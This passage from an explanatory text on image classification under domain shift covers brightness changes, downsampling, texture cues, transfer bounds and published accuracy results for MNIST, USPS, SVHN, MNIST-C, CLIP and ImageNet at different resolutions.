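| Half as strong, with haze (a = 0.5, c = 0.3) | 0.7, 0.4 | 2.1 − 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.2 | A |

Dimming halves the pixels' contribution but leaves the constant unchanged, so the constant now outweighs the pixels. Haze then adds c times the sum of the weights, here 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which happens to restore the original answer. A positive gain would never change the answer of a classifier whose weights sum to zero and whose constant is zero, because its score depends only on differences between pixels.

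No information disappears in this model, since x = (x′ − c)/a recovers the original image, so any loss of accuracy is entirely mismatch loss. A developer can remove the change without knowing a or c by subtracting the image's mean brightness and dividing by its standard deviation. All three versions above then become (1, −1). This doesn't work for a reversal of polarity, where a is −1 and c is 1, because the result is still a negative of the original. House numbers come in both polarities, so standardising the brightness can't make them all look like MNIST digits.

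Real light can destroy information in ways the formula leaves out. If the gain is 2, every pixel above 0.5 hits the maximum and the differences among them vanish. If the gain is 0.05, an image stored with 256 shades keeps only 14, and sensor noise may hide the small differences that remain. Shadows give different parts of the image different gains, so a single correction for the whole image is not enough.

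### Downsampling as a low-pass filter

Any image is a sum of wave patterns that alternate between light and dark, some coarse and some fine. Recording one cycle takes at least two pixels, one for the light part and one for the dark, so a grid n pixels wide can hold at most n/2 cycles across. Before shrinking an image, good resizing software applies a low-pass filter, which removes the patterns that are too fine for the new grid.

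| Change in width | Most cycles before | Most cycles after | Shortest cycle that survives, in old pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 16 pixels | 14 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 224 to 16 pixels | 112 | 8 | 28 |

Shrinking an MNIST image to 16 pixels wide removes only its finest detail. Strokes two pixels wide with two-pixel gaps repeat every four pixels and remain barely visible, with less contrast. If the gaps are one pixel wide, the pattern repeats every three pixels and the strokes merge. Shrinking a photograph from 224 pixels wide to 16 removes much more detail. For example, leopard spots that repeat every 20 pixels blur into a plain yellowish coat.

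Software that shrinks an image by keeping some pixels and dropping the rest can turn fine patterns into false, coarser ones, which is worse than losing them. On a 16-pixel grid, a pattern of 10 cycles appears as one of 16 − 10 = 6 cycles. Averaging over each new pixel's area, as in the earlier USPS example, cuts the false pattern's contrast to about half but doesn't remove it. Two programs can therefore shrink the same image to the same size and produce different results, and a classifier trained on images from one program may do worse on images from the other.

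The sampling limit describes which patterns survive, but an object can remain recognisable after losing its fine patterns. People can still read USPS digits on a 16-by-16-pixel grid because they only have to choose among ten shapes, and many of the differences between those shapes are coarse.

### How blurring merges classes

Some differences between classes depend on fine detail. A 3 whose ends curl almost closed may differ from an 8 only by two narrow gaps. If shrinking the image fills the gaps, the two digits can become identical, and no classifier can then get both right.

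Suppose 10% of the shrunken images could be either digit, and 60% of those are 8s. The best possible classifier labels them all 8 and is wrong on 40% of them, or 4% of all images. Matched training can't recover these 4 percentage points, so they are information loss, and λ must be at least 0.04. Shrinking cannot reduce the lowest achievable error, because anyone with the large image could shrink it and apply the same classifier.

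For the same reason, a change of resolution is not a pure covariate shift. Suppose the source contains a few images that look exactly like the merged ones, and all of them are 8s written with a thick pen. The probability that such an image is an 8 is then 100% in the source but 60% in the target. If the source contains no such images, there are no source label probabilities to compare, and the overlap condition fails instead. In either case, guarantees that require both unchanged label probabilities and overlap don't apply.

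### Texture as an unreliable cue

Texture can mislead a classifier even when the image is sharp and well lit. Suppose two equally common classes differ in shape and texture. Shape indicates the right class in 80% of images in both the source and target domains. Texture indicates the right class in 95% of source images but only 50% of target images, which is chance level. Assume that the two cues err independently.

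Texture is so much more reliable than shape in the source that the best classifier there follows texture whenever the two conflict, so it doesn't need shape. This classifier scores 95% on the source and 50% on the target. Matched training would produce a classifier that follows shape and scores 80% on the target. Of the 45 points lost, 30 are therefore mismatch loss. The other 15 are information loss, because texture in the target no longer indicates the class.

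If texture instead pointed to the *wrong* class in 95% of target images, the first classifier would score 5%. A classifier with matched training would score 95% by reversing the rule, so the whole loss would be mismatch loss. A very low score is therefore not evidence that information is missing.

The example is small enough to calculate Ben-David and colleagues' limit exactly. Let H contain the texture rule, the shape rule, their opposites and the two constant answers. The texture rule has a source error of 0.05. The texture and shape rules disagree on 23% of source images and 50% of target images, which makes d/2 equal to 0.27. The shape rule has the lowest combined source and target error, so λ is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The limit is 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.72. The texture rule's actual target error is 0.50, so the limit is correct, but it is higher than the error expected from random guessing.

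### Why transfer can be harder in one direction

Swapping the source and the target doesn't change d or λ, so Ben-David and colleagues' limit on target error is the same in both directions if the source error is the same. But in experiments, transfer is often much easier in one direction than the other, as Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020) note in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*.

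They show how this can happen with images that consist of a single number, where the classes meet at 0.5. The images are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the wide domain and from 0.45 to 0.55 in the narrow one. A classifier trained on the wide domain that puts the boundary at 0.52 gets 2% of that domain wrong but 20% of the narrow one, where the hard cases are concentrated. A classifier that gets 2% of the narrow domain wrong has its boundary 0.002 away from 0.5, so it gets only 0.2% of the wide domain wrong. In both directions d/2 is 0.9, so the limit is 92%.

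Zhang and colleagues address this by calculating the distance using only classifiers with low source error. The resulting distance is zero from narrow to wide and positive from wide to narrow.

A narrow source can also transfer worse than a broad one. In another of their examples, one domain fills a square and the other is a horizontal line across its middle. The left half of the square is one class and the right half is the other. A linear classifier trained on the square learns that the boundary is vertical, so it also works on the line. Training on the line shows where the boundary crosses the line but not the boundary's angle, and a badly tilted boundary misclassifies nearly half the square. MNIST may be like the line. All its digits are light on black, so many different networks could do equally well on it and behave quite differently on a dark digit against brick. SVHN has both light-on-dark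 and dark-on-light digits, on many backgrounds, which should constrain a network more.

The transfer exponent ρ, which *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) examines, expresses the difficulty of transfer in one direction. It relates excess error, the error beyond that of the best classifier in H, in the two domains. When both share the same best classifier,

excess target error ≤ C × (excess source error)^(1/ρ)

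for some constant C. According to *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), n source examples are then worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples, apart from constants. With ρ = 2, the 60,000 training digits of MNIST would be worth about 245 labelled target images. With ρ below 1, source examples are worth more than target ones, for instance because more of them lie near the boundary between classes.

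The constant C also matters. *Help Me Help You* (2024) shows that, under covariate shift with overlap, ρ = 1 works if C is the largest ratio of an image's probability in the target to its probability in the source. That ratio is 10 from the wide domain to the narrow one, which matches the rise in error from 2% to 20%. For real image collections, estimating ρ and C requires labelled target images, because both depend on errors in the target. A developer who has those images can measure the loss of accuracy directly.

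## Training on one digit dataset and testing on another

The limits from learning theory are too loose to predict a score, so researchers have to measure the loss in accuracy for each pair of datasets. Choi and colleagues did this for all six train-test pairings of MNIST, USPS and SVHN. They used 28×28 greyscale images throughout and trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on each dataset for 80 epochs (passes through the training images). The table gives the percentage of test digits each network labelled correctly.

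| Trained on | MNIST test digits | USPS test digits | SVHN test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | **98.8** | 43.1 | 23.7 |
| USPS | 57.3 | **95.2** | 25.7 |
| SVHN | 57.1 | 59.7 | **86.9** |

The bold figures are in-domain accuracy, where the training and test images come from the same dataset, and the other six are source-only accuracy. All the figures in a column are measured on the same test images, and the bold figure is 35 to 63 points higher than the others.

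Most of the loss therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test data, for other dataset pairs as well as MNIST to SVHN. Accuracy falls by 56 points from MNIST to USPS, and training on USPS instead recovers 52 of them. When a network trained on SVHN is tested on scanned digits, training on those digits instead recovers more than the whole loss, because they are easier to classify than SVHN's house numbers.

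### Why transfer works better from SVHN

A network trained on SVHN scores 57.1% on MNIST, but one trained on MNIST scores only 23.7% on SVHN. Part of this 33-point difference is because SVHN is harder. Even when networks are trained and tested on the same dataset, accuracy is 12 points lower on SVHN than on MNIST. Subtracting those 12 points leaves about 21 unexplained. The same calculation for USPS and SVHN leaves about 26.

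The number of training images doesn't seem to be the reason. MNIST and SVHN have similar numbers. USPS has only an eighth as many as MNIST, yet the network trained on USPS did slightly better on SVHN than the one trained on MNIST.

Variety in the training data is a likelier explanation. French, Mackiewicz and Fisher (2017), in *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation*, point out that MNIST digits are uniform in size, proportions and brightness range, while SVHN digits are not. As the example of the square and the line suggested, a classifier trained on uniform images has more room to learn rules that fail on other images. The paper's results fit this explanation. Plain networks scored 66.5% when trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST, but 25.4% when trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN. The MNIST-to-SVHN score rose to 62% when French and colleagues randomly reversed the polarity of the MNIST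 training images and varied their brightness, contrast and geometry.

Whether it is easier to train on MNIST and test on USPS or to do the reverse depends on the experiment. Choi and colleagues' network did 14 points better when trained on USPS and tested on MNIST than in the other direction, while French and colleagues' network did 4 points worse.

### Which wrong answers the networks give

A confusion matrix shows how often a classifier gives each answer for each true digit. Choi and colleagues published confusion matrices only for networks trained with domain adaptation on unlabelled target images, so the matrices may not reflect the errors of the networks in the table above, which had no domain adaptation. They published none for the two pairings of MNIST with USPS.

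On house numbers, the networks adapted from MNIST to SVHN and from SVHN to MNIST both predicted 1 more often than any other digit. Across the confusion matrices, the networks often misclassified 7s, 0s and 4s as 1s. The network adapted from USPS to SVHN was biased towards 2 instead, correctly classifying 63% of the 2s but less than 40% of every other digit.

Choi and colleagues suggest that 7s look like 1s, which is plausible, but 0s don't look much like 1s. French and colleagues found a different cause when they adapted a network from MNIST to SVHN and recorded its answers after every epoch. The error rate on SVHN fell at first, then rose as more and more of the answers became 1, the most common digit in SVHN. They concluded that the network had learned to distinguish SVHN images from MNIST images and was labelling the SVHN images 1.

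If something similar happened to Choi and colleagues' networks, the excess of 1s is a side effect of adaptation and is little evidence of how a network without adaptation classifies house numbers. It would also explain why accuracy was generally highest for 1, since a network that labels every image as 1 gets all the 1s right.

### From MNIST to four other datasets

*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares many training methods that use only the first 10,000 MNIST training images. The baseline is plain training, which only minimises the error on those images.

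| Target | Accuracy | Main differences from MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| USPS | 76.9% | Coarser grid, different framing and writers |
| MNIST-M | 52.7% | Photographic texture, colour, changing polarity and contrast |
| SYN | 39.7% | Printed digits, colour, changing polarity and position, blur, neighbouring digits |
| SVHN | 27.8% | Most of SYN's differences, plus real cameras, outdoor light and clutter |

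Broadly, accuracy falls further from top to bottom as the datasets differ from MNIST in more ways. The loss is smallest on the dataset most like MNIST and largest on the one that differs in nearly every respect. *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization* (2021) also conjectures that MNIST and USPS share very similar stroke styles.

But the changes don't accumulate from one dataset to the next. MNIST-M has none of the resolution or framing changes of USPS, and SYN drops the photographic texture of MNIST-M while adding fonts and neighbouring digits. The 24-point difference between USPS and MNIST-M therefore doesn't isolate the effect of texture, nor does the 13-point difference between MNIST-M and SYN isolate the effect of printing. The SVHN score is also less informative than it looks, since a program that always answered "1" would score 19.6%.

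The order of the steps also depends on the network. In *Domain Generalization via Universal Non-volume Preserving Approach*, Truong, Duong and colleagues (2019) trained five network designs on 50,000 MNIST digits.

| Network | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 99.1% | 55.9% |
| VGG | 99.4% | 50.7% |
| DenseNet | 99.2% | 41.2% |
| AlexNet | 99.2% | 40.1% |
| ResNet | 98.0% | 35.4% |

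The five networks differ by 1.4 points on MNIST and by more than 20 on MNIST-M, so in-domain accuracy barely predicted which would fail. LeNet, the oldest and simplest of the five, did best. With a ResNet, accuracy on MNIST-M would fall below the 39.7% that Heidari and colleagues list for SYN with LeNet. Neither paper tested all five networks on all four targets, so these figures don't show whether accuracy on SYN would have fallen as well.

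The origin of the plain-training figures is also unclear. Heidari and colleagues say they repeated all their experiments five times, but they give standard deviations for their own method's row and not for this one. They may have copied the figures from an earlier paper, in which case their training settings may not apply. The protocol predates their paper. *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (2021) also trains on the first 10,000 MNIST images, following earlier work that includes *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (Qiao, Zhao and Peng, 2020).

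Most of the losses in the row are avoidable, whatever its origin. Heidari and colleagues' own method, which adds altered copies of the MNIST digits but no images from the target datasets, reached 70.1% accuracy on SVHN, 79.8% on SYN, 85.2% on MNIST-M and 96.0% on USPS.

### Why results from MNIST to USPS disagree

For training on MNIST and testing on USPS, Choi and colleagues report 43.1%, while Heidari and colleagues list 76.9%. Other published baselines help show which figure is unusual. Choi and colleagues were replicating *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017). In *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) tested plain training both on samples of the images and on all of them.

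| Experiment | MNIST images used for MNIST to USPS | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tzeng and colleagues | 2,000 | 75.2% | 57.1% | 60.1% |
| Saito and colleagues | 2,000 | 76.7% | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| Saito and colleagues | All | 79.4% | – | – |
| French and colleagues | All | 82.0% | 77.6% | 66.5% |
| Heidari and colleagues | 10,000 | 76.9% | – | – |
| Choi and colleagues | Apparently all | 43.1% | 57.3% | 57.1% |

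Apart from the 43.1%, Choi and colleagues' results in the table are close to those of Tzeng and colleagues, whose network design they copied. So whatever lowered that score affected transfer from MNIST to USPS much more than the other two transfers.

The papers document several differences, but none of them seems large enough on its own.

- *Training images.* Saito and colleagues gained less than 3 points by using all the images instead of a sample. Using more images should therefore have raised Choi and colleagues' score slightly.
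- *Resizing.* Choi and colleagues enlarged the USPS digits to 28×28, which makes them taller than MNIST digits. But French and colleagues also enlarged them to 28×28 and got 82.0%, and *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes the same step. None of these papers mentions cropping the MNIST margin first.
- *Length of training.* Heidari and colleagues give 50 epochs for a set of 10,000 images, so their network would have seen far fewer images in total than one trained for 80 epochs on 60,000. French and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, however, and did better than either.
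- *Network.* Tzeng and colleagues got 75.2% with a LeNet of the same design, and Heidari and colleagues also use a LeNet.

The combination of noise and training length could still matter. French and colleagues added random noise to every training image even in their simplest set-up, which may have protected their network from the effects of long training. Choi and colleagues didn't add this noise, and they warn that 80 epochs may not suit every pair of datasets. Perhaps their network kept adjusting to fine details of MNIST, such as stroke width and exact position, that USPS doesn't share. This is a conjecture, because nobody has published that network's accuracy on USPS at each stage of training.

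An error in scaling pixel values could also explain the discrepancy. USPS and MNIST files use different ranges, and Choi and colleagues don't describe how they scaled them. However, such an error would probably harm transfer from USPS to MNIST as well. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the discrepancy is more than 30 points, while Tzeng and colleagues and French and colleagues report standard deviations of 1 to 2 points over repeated runs of transfer from MNIST to USPS. Choi and colleagues report a single figure for each pair of datasets, so the spread in their own set-up is unknown.

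The agreement among the other papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers often copy baselines. *Semi-Supervised Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2021) lists 57.1 ± 1.7% from USPS to MNIST and 60.1 ± 1.1% from SVHN to MNIST, which match Tzeng and colleagues' figures, including the standard deviations. The 75.2% that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues list for the sampled protocol also matches. Still, at least three groups with different networks got between 75% and 82%, so that range is a better estimate for plain training than 43%.

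Slightly shifting the training digits matters more than most of the differences above. When French and colleagues shifted the MNIST training digits at random by up to two pixels, accuracy on USPS rose from 82.0% to 95.4%. A network trained on USPS itself with the same shifts scored 97.7%, so the coarse USPS grid can explain only a few points of the loss. Most of the loss seems to come from differences in how the digits are framed. A baseline labelled "source only" may or may not include such shifts, so readers have to check before comparing two papers.

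### Single edits that break an MNIST classifier

Edited copies of MNIST allow a more direct test of individual changes. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) made 15 versions of the MNIST test set, each with one kind of edit. They tested a standard convolutional network trained on ordinary MNIST, then trained it further on digits edited in the same way. They also tested other designs, including a capsule network, whose small groups of units are meant to represent the parts of an object and their positions. The table gives accuracy for the unedited digits and nine of the edits.

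| Edit | Standard network | Capsule network | Standard network after training on this edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Brightening | 97.3% | 19.7% | 99.3% |
| Change of size | 96.0% | 96.3% | 99.4% |
| Impulse noise (random black or white pixels) | 95.2% | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Blur as through frosted glass | 94.0% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 90.6% | 99.3% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 16.3% | 99.3% |
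| Reversed polarity in a central stripe | 91.5% | 30.3% | 99.3% |
| Outlines instead of solid strokes | 67.2% | 78.5% | 99.1% |
| Shift in position | 56.3% | 63.7% | 99.1% |

The standard network kept more than 91% accuracy on 13 of the 15 edits. The exceptions were shifting the digit's position and Canny edge detection, which replaces each solid stroke with its outline. Neither edit makes the digit hard for a person to read. Shifting the digits lowered accuracy by 43 points, and training on shifted digits recovered nearly all of that, so almost all of the loss was mismatch loss. The same is true for outlines. This makes it less surprising that two-pixel shifts during training helped so much with USPS.

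Brightness and fog barely reduced the standard network's accuracy but cut the capsule network's to less than 20%, even though the capsule network was slightly more accurate on unedited digits. Mu and Gilmer also tested three networks that earlier researchers had trained to resist adversarial changes (tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors). Their accuracy on brightened digits was between 10% and 45%. At least one of them resists adversarial changes by treating each pixel as either black or white, with the cut-off near 0.5. That works on ordinary MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1, but brightening may push the black background past the cut-off. So how much accuracy a network loses when the lighting changes depends heavily on which rules it has learned, even among networks that are almost equally accurate on MNIST.

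Training a network on some edits doesn't reliably improve its accuracy on others. When Mu and Gilmer trained the standard network on 30 of their 31 edits and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56.3% to 87.4%, but accuracy on striped digits fell from 91.5% to 75.4%.

Mu and Gilmer adjusted the strength of each edit until networks lost accuracy while people could still read the digits. A stronger fog or a smaller shift would change how the edits rank, so the ranking doesn't show how much each factor matters in practice. Their main 15 edits also leave out a pure loss of resolution, which matters for USPS, and a reversal of polarity across the whole image, which matters for SVHN, although they released both among the other 16.

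### Reading digits without a digit dataset

Vision-language models can classify digits without training on any of these datasets. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who built CLIP, reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that its zero-shot accuracy on MNIST was 88%. This was well above the 57% to 67% accuracy of networks trained on SVHN, but below that of a simple linear classifier trained on MNIST's raw pixels. The researchers searched CLIP's training images and found almost none that resembled MNIST digits. CLIP's very large and varied training set thus helped a great deal, but it didn't make up for the lack of similar examples.

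CLIP got 51% of the whole house numbers in SVHN right. This score isn't comparable with the single-digit scores above, because one wrong digit makes the whole number count as wrong. For two-digit numbers with independent errors, 51% corresponds to about 71% per digit. These results are from a 2021 model and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Keeping the target and changing the source

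Dataset pairs support the strongest inferences when several training sources are tested on the same target, because the information in the test images then stays constant. French and colleagues' plain networks scored 25.4% on the photographed digits of SVHN after training on MNIST, 86.9% after training on the rendered digits of SYN, and about 96% after training on SVHN itself. Real cameras, outdoor light and clutter together therefore lowered the SYN-trained network's accuracy by at most about 9 points compared with training on SVHN.

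This doesn't mean that the effects of cameras and light are small in general. SYN imitates SVHN's blur and colours, so the network had already trained on versions of some of those effects. SYN also has about eight times as many training images as MNIST.

Training on several digit datasets together helps with some test datasets much more than others. *Hallucinating Agnostic Images to Generalize Across Domains* (2018) reports results for plain training on three datasets at once. *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a similar experiment with five datasets, testing on each in turn after training on others.

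| Target | MNIST as the only source | Three sources | Several sources, five-dataset experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 24–32% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| MNIST-M | 35–64% | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| USPS | 43–82% | – | 93.7% |
| SYN | 40% | – | 83.6% |

The ranges in the MNIST column cover the plain networks in the papers above, trained without shifted or otherwise altered copies of the images. Accuracy on SVHN more than doubles with the extra sources, presumably because SYN is among them. Accuracy on MNIST-M is no higher than the best result from MNIST alone, 63.6%. None of the other datasets has digits that switch between light and dark within a single stroke, which may be why they help so little. The network trained on the combined sources also did worse on SVHN than French and colleagues' network trained on SYN alone. The papers used different networks and training procedures, so this doesn't prove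 that the extra datasets lowered accuracy, but it does show that adding sources doesn't guarantee a better result than using one source that resembles the target.

None of these comparisons identifies the factor responsible. Training on SYN instead of MNIST raises accuracy on SVHN by 61 points, but the two datasets differ in typeface, colour, polarity, position, blur, neighbouring digits and number of images. Any one of these could account for most of the gain, or several might help only in combination. To separate them, an experimenter would have to render versions of SYN that each lack one feature, train a network on each version, and test every network on the same house numbers.

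## Experiments that change only the resolution

Resolution is easier to isolate than typeface or clutter, because software can shrink any photograph without changing its subject, lighting or viewpoint. Some experimenters then enlarge the small copy to the network's usual input size, which removes detail but keeps objects the same size as before. Others feed in the small copy directly, so the objects are also smaller in the network's input, which separately reduces accuracy.

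### Blurred photographs as a stand-in

In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, to test four convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet. They blurred the photographs instead of shrinking them, partly to imitate small or distant objects that a camera records at low resolution.

All four networks lost a lot of accuracy even at moderate blur. VGG-16, for example, recognised a Persian cat in the original photograph but labelled a slightly blurred copy "toy poodle". Dodge and Karam suggest that the networks relied on particular textures, which blur removes. JPEG compression had little effect on accuracy until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

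The paper calls training on degraded images an "obvious solution" but leaves it for later work, so its results can't show how much of the loss was avoidable. In the blur study described earlier, from the same year, retraining the network recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Sixty-six models on shrunken photographs

Pathak and colleagues ran zero-shot tests of 66 vision-language models from 10 families on 15 datasets. The datasets include ImageNet, four of its variants, and collections covering pets, cars, aircraft, flowers, food, surface textures and satellite images. They shrank each test image to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels across, then enlarged it again.

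The table gives average accuracy over the 15 datasets for two of the networks, which have about 150 million weights each.

| Width after shrinking | EVA-CLIP | MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 224 (not shrunk) | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| 128 | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| 64 | 65.2% | 62.9% |
| 32 | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| 16 | 28.1% | 23.4% |

Shrinking images from 224 pixels on a side to 64 discards 92% of the pixels but lowers EVA-CLIP's accuracy by only about 4 points. Shrinking them further to 16 lowers it by another 37. All the model families follow roughly this pattern, with accuracy falling slightly at 64 pixels and much more steeply below 32.

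Pathak and colleagues didn't train any model on shrunken images from the test datasets, so the usual subtraction can't separate these losses into information loss and mismatch loss. Comparing the two columns still gives a minimum for the mismatch loss. The networks are almost equally accurate at full size, but at 32 pixels EVA-CLIP is 6.5 points ahead of MetaCLIP. Both received the same shrunken images, so at least 6.5 points of MetaCLIP's loss can't be due to missing information.

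The small images also contain more information than the accuracy suggests. On 16-pixel photographs of pets, EVA-CLIP picked the right breed out of 37 52% of the time, and the right breed was among its five best guesses 85% of the time. Five random guesses would include it 14% of the time. The researchers describe many errors as near misses, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle, but they chose these examples by hand, and some, such as a church and a volcano, are less convincing.

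### How the choice of score changes the ranking

The correction described earlier prevents a model with near-chance accuracy from getting a high relative accuracy on a dataset, but averaging over several datasets creates a different problem.

The 66 networks rank in much the same order on most of the 15 datasets as they do on ImageNet. A plain average across the datasets therefore gives almost exactly the ImageNet ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The average has a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking on satellite images, so those images hardly affect it.

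Pathak and colleagues instead calculate a weighted average,

weighted score = Σ (w × Γ) / Σ w

where Γ is a network's corrected relative accuracy on one dataset and w is that dataset's weight. A search program chose the weights to make the final ranking agree better with the neglected datasets. Satellite images got a weight of 1, ImageNet 0.16 and a collection of everyday objects 0.01. The correlation with the satellite ranking rose to 0.49. The researchers recommend this score for comparing models and warn that it may not reflect a model's true robustness.

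The two scores can lead to different conclusions. The next table shows five versions of CLIP, all trained on the same captioned images. RN50 and RN50x64 are convolutional networks, and the ViTs are vision transformers.

| Version | Weights | Plain average, 32 pixels | Plain average, 16 pixels | Weighted score, 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 102 million | 32.8% | 10.0% | 17.2% |
| RN50x64 | 623 million | 44.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% |
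| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 53.0% | 21.0% | 19.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 63.4% | 25.7% | 18.2% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 428 million | 61.1% | 24.4% | 17.8% |

By the plain average, the transformers keep about twice as much of their accuracy at 16 pixels as the convolutional networks. Even the smallest transformer does better than a convolutional network with four times as many weights. By the weighted score, the gap shrinks to a few points, and the larger network of each type does worse than the smaller one. At 32 pixels, the larger networks do better by both scores. Pathak and colleagues found that larger models resist low resolution better, but their finding is an average over many models. Whether it holds for CLIP at 16 pixels depends on the score used.

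### Pretraining data, fine-tuning and input size

More pretraining data didn't reliably help. Networks trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of captioned web images, generally did better than networks trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more image-caption pairs. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion pairs, did worse than many models trained on far fewer. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data matters more than the quantity. But they acknowledge that they didn't examine what the collections contain, so we don't know what caused the difference. One collection might simply include more small or blurry pictures.

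The evidence about fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) is weaker. The researchers report that fine-tuned versions of two older models, ALBEF and BLIP, are less robust on satellite images and aircraft. On aircraft, though, the ALBEF and BLIP versions in their list of near-chance results score below 7% even at full resolution, and most fall to between 1% and 2% at 16 pixels, where guessing would score 1%. Correcting for guessing can also reverse the comparison between a model and its fine-tuned version. After fine-tuning on captioned photographs, one ALBEF model's plain relative accuracy falls from 34% to 27%, but its corrected relative accuracy rises from 4% to 11%.

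Models that take larger images also tend to lose more accuracy. In the table, the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14 is 1 to 2 points below the 224-pixel version. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the extra enlargement causes this. It could matter because ViT-L/14 cuts its input into patches 14 pixels wide. A 16-pixel image enlarged to 224 pixels fills 16 patches across, so each patch is as wide as one original pixel. Enlarged to 336 pixels, the same image fills 24 patches across, and each patch is two-thirds as wide as an original pixel. The network then has to combine more patches that each contain less of the image. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't vary the enlargement by itself. A model with higher full-size accuracy could also score lower on relative accuracy without getting fewer of the small images right.

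### Early layers and late layers

Shrinking an image changes the outputs of EVA-CLIP's early layers more than those of its later layers. Dodge and Karam had found the opposite in VGG-16, where blur barely changed the first layer's output but substantially changed the last convolutional layer's.

Both findings may be right, because the experiments differ in almost every respect. Dodge and Karam inspected how a convolutional network trained only to name classes responded to a single photograph of a cat. Pathak and colleagues measured a transformer trained on captions, using images as small as 16 pixels across. They have some further evidence that their finding holds for their own model, since a repair they tested helped more when it acted from the first layers onwards than only near the end.

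### Why objects look larger in training than in testing

The usual way of preparing ImageNet photographs creates a mismatch between training and test images even at the same resolution. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) traced the mismatch to the cropping software.

During training, the software picks a random rectangle covering anything from about 8% of each photograph to all of it, and resizes it to the network's input size, often 224×224 pixels. The network therefore gets a different crop in each pass through the data. During testing, the software resizes the whole photograph so that its shorter side is slightly larger than the input, typically 256 pixels, and cuts a 224-pixel square from the centre.

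A photograph 500 pixels square might show a dog 100 pixels tall. In training, a crop of that photograph might be 350 pixels wide. Resizing the crop to 224 pixels multiplies every length by 0.64, so the dog becomes 64 pixels tall. In testing, resizing the whole photograph from 500 to 256 pixels multiplies every length by 0.512, so the dog becomes 51 pixels tall, 20% smaller than in training.

For a square photograph, the general formula is

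size in testing / size in training = s × (resized width in testing) / (input width in training)

where s is the width of the training crop divided by the width of the photograph. For the dog, s is 0.7 and the ratio is 0.7 × 256/224 = 0.8. This is also about the average ratio under the standard settings. At the extreme, s is 0.28 and an object in testing is about a third of its size in training.

A convolutional network has no built-in way to recognise the same shape at a different size, so it has to learn each size from examples.

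### Why training at a lower resolution can help

If objects appear 0.8 times as large in test images as in training images, enlarging the test images by a factor of 1.25 should correct the mismatch. For a network trained at 224 pixels, that means testing at about 280. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% at 224 pixels to a peak of 78.4% at 288.

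The alternative is to keep the test images at 224 pixels and train on smaller ones, which makes the objects smaller in training. A network trained at 160 pixels scored 77.3% on 224-pixel images, slightly above the network trained at 224. The smaller training images contained less detail, but the better match in object size made up for it.

To check whether random cropping was responsible, the researchers trained other networks with crops of a fixed size. The gain from testing the 224-pixel network on larger images fell from 1.4 points to 0.6, so random cropping seems to explain most, but not all, of the effect.

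Enlarging or shrinking the test images also causes a problem, because it changes the spread of the numbers that reach the final layer. Near its end, a ResNet-50 divides the image into a coarse grid, computes 2,048 numbers for each cell, and averages each number over the whole grid. A 224-pixel image gives a 7×7 grid, a 448-pixel image 14×14 and a 64-pixel image only 2×2. An average over four cells varies much more than an average over 49. Reducing the input from 224 to 64 pixels raised the share of averages that were exactly zero from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 from 1.2% to 11.9%. The final layer, which turns these averages into a class, had not been trained on averages with this spread.

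Even a one-pixel change in image size can affect accuracy. When the researchers raised the test size one pixel at a time, accuracy rose unevenly, with drops at multiples of 32, where the size of the grid changes. A large drop came just after 256 pixels. They therefore used only multiples of 32 in their main experiments.

### What brief fine-tuning recovers

Touvron and colleagues then fine-tuned only the final layer and the rescaling step just before the averaging, using ordinary training photographs resized to the test resolution. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

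| Test width | Trained at 224, before | After | Trained at 128, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% | 41.7% | 48.3% | 53.7% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 67.7% | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| 224 | 77.0% | 77.1% | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| 384 | 77.7% | 79.0% | 69.6% | 74.8% |
| 448 | 76.6% | 78.4% | 65.8% | 73.0% |

The fine-tuning does almost nothing when the training and test resolutions are equal, and helps more as the gap between them grows. It raises the best test size for the network trained at 224 pixels from 288 pixels to 384. Larger networks gained too. The accuracy of one with 829 million weights rose from 85.4% at 224 pixels to 86.4% at 320.

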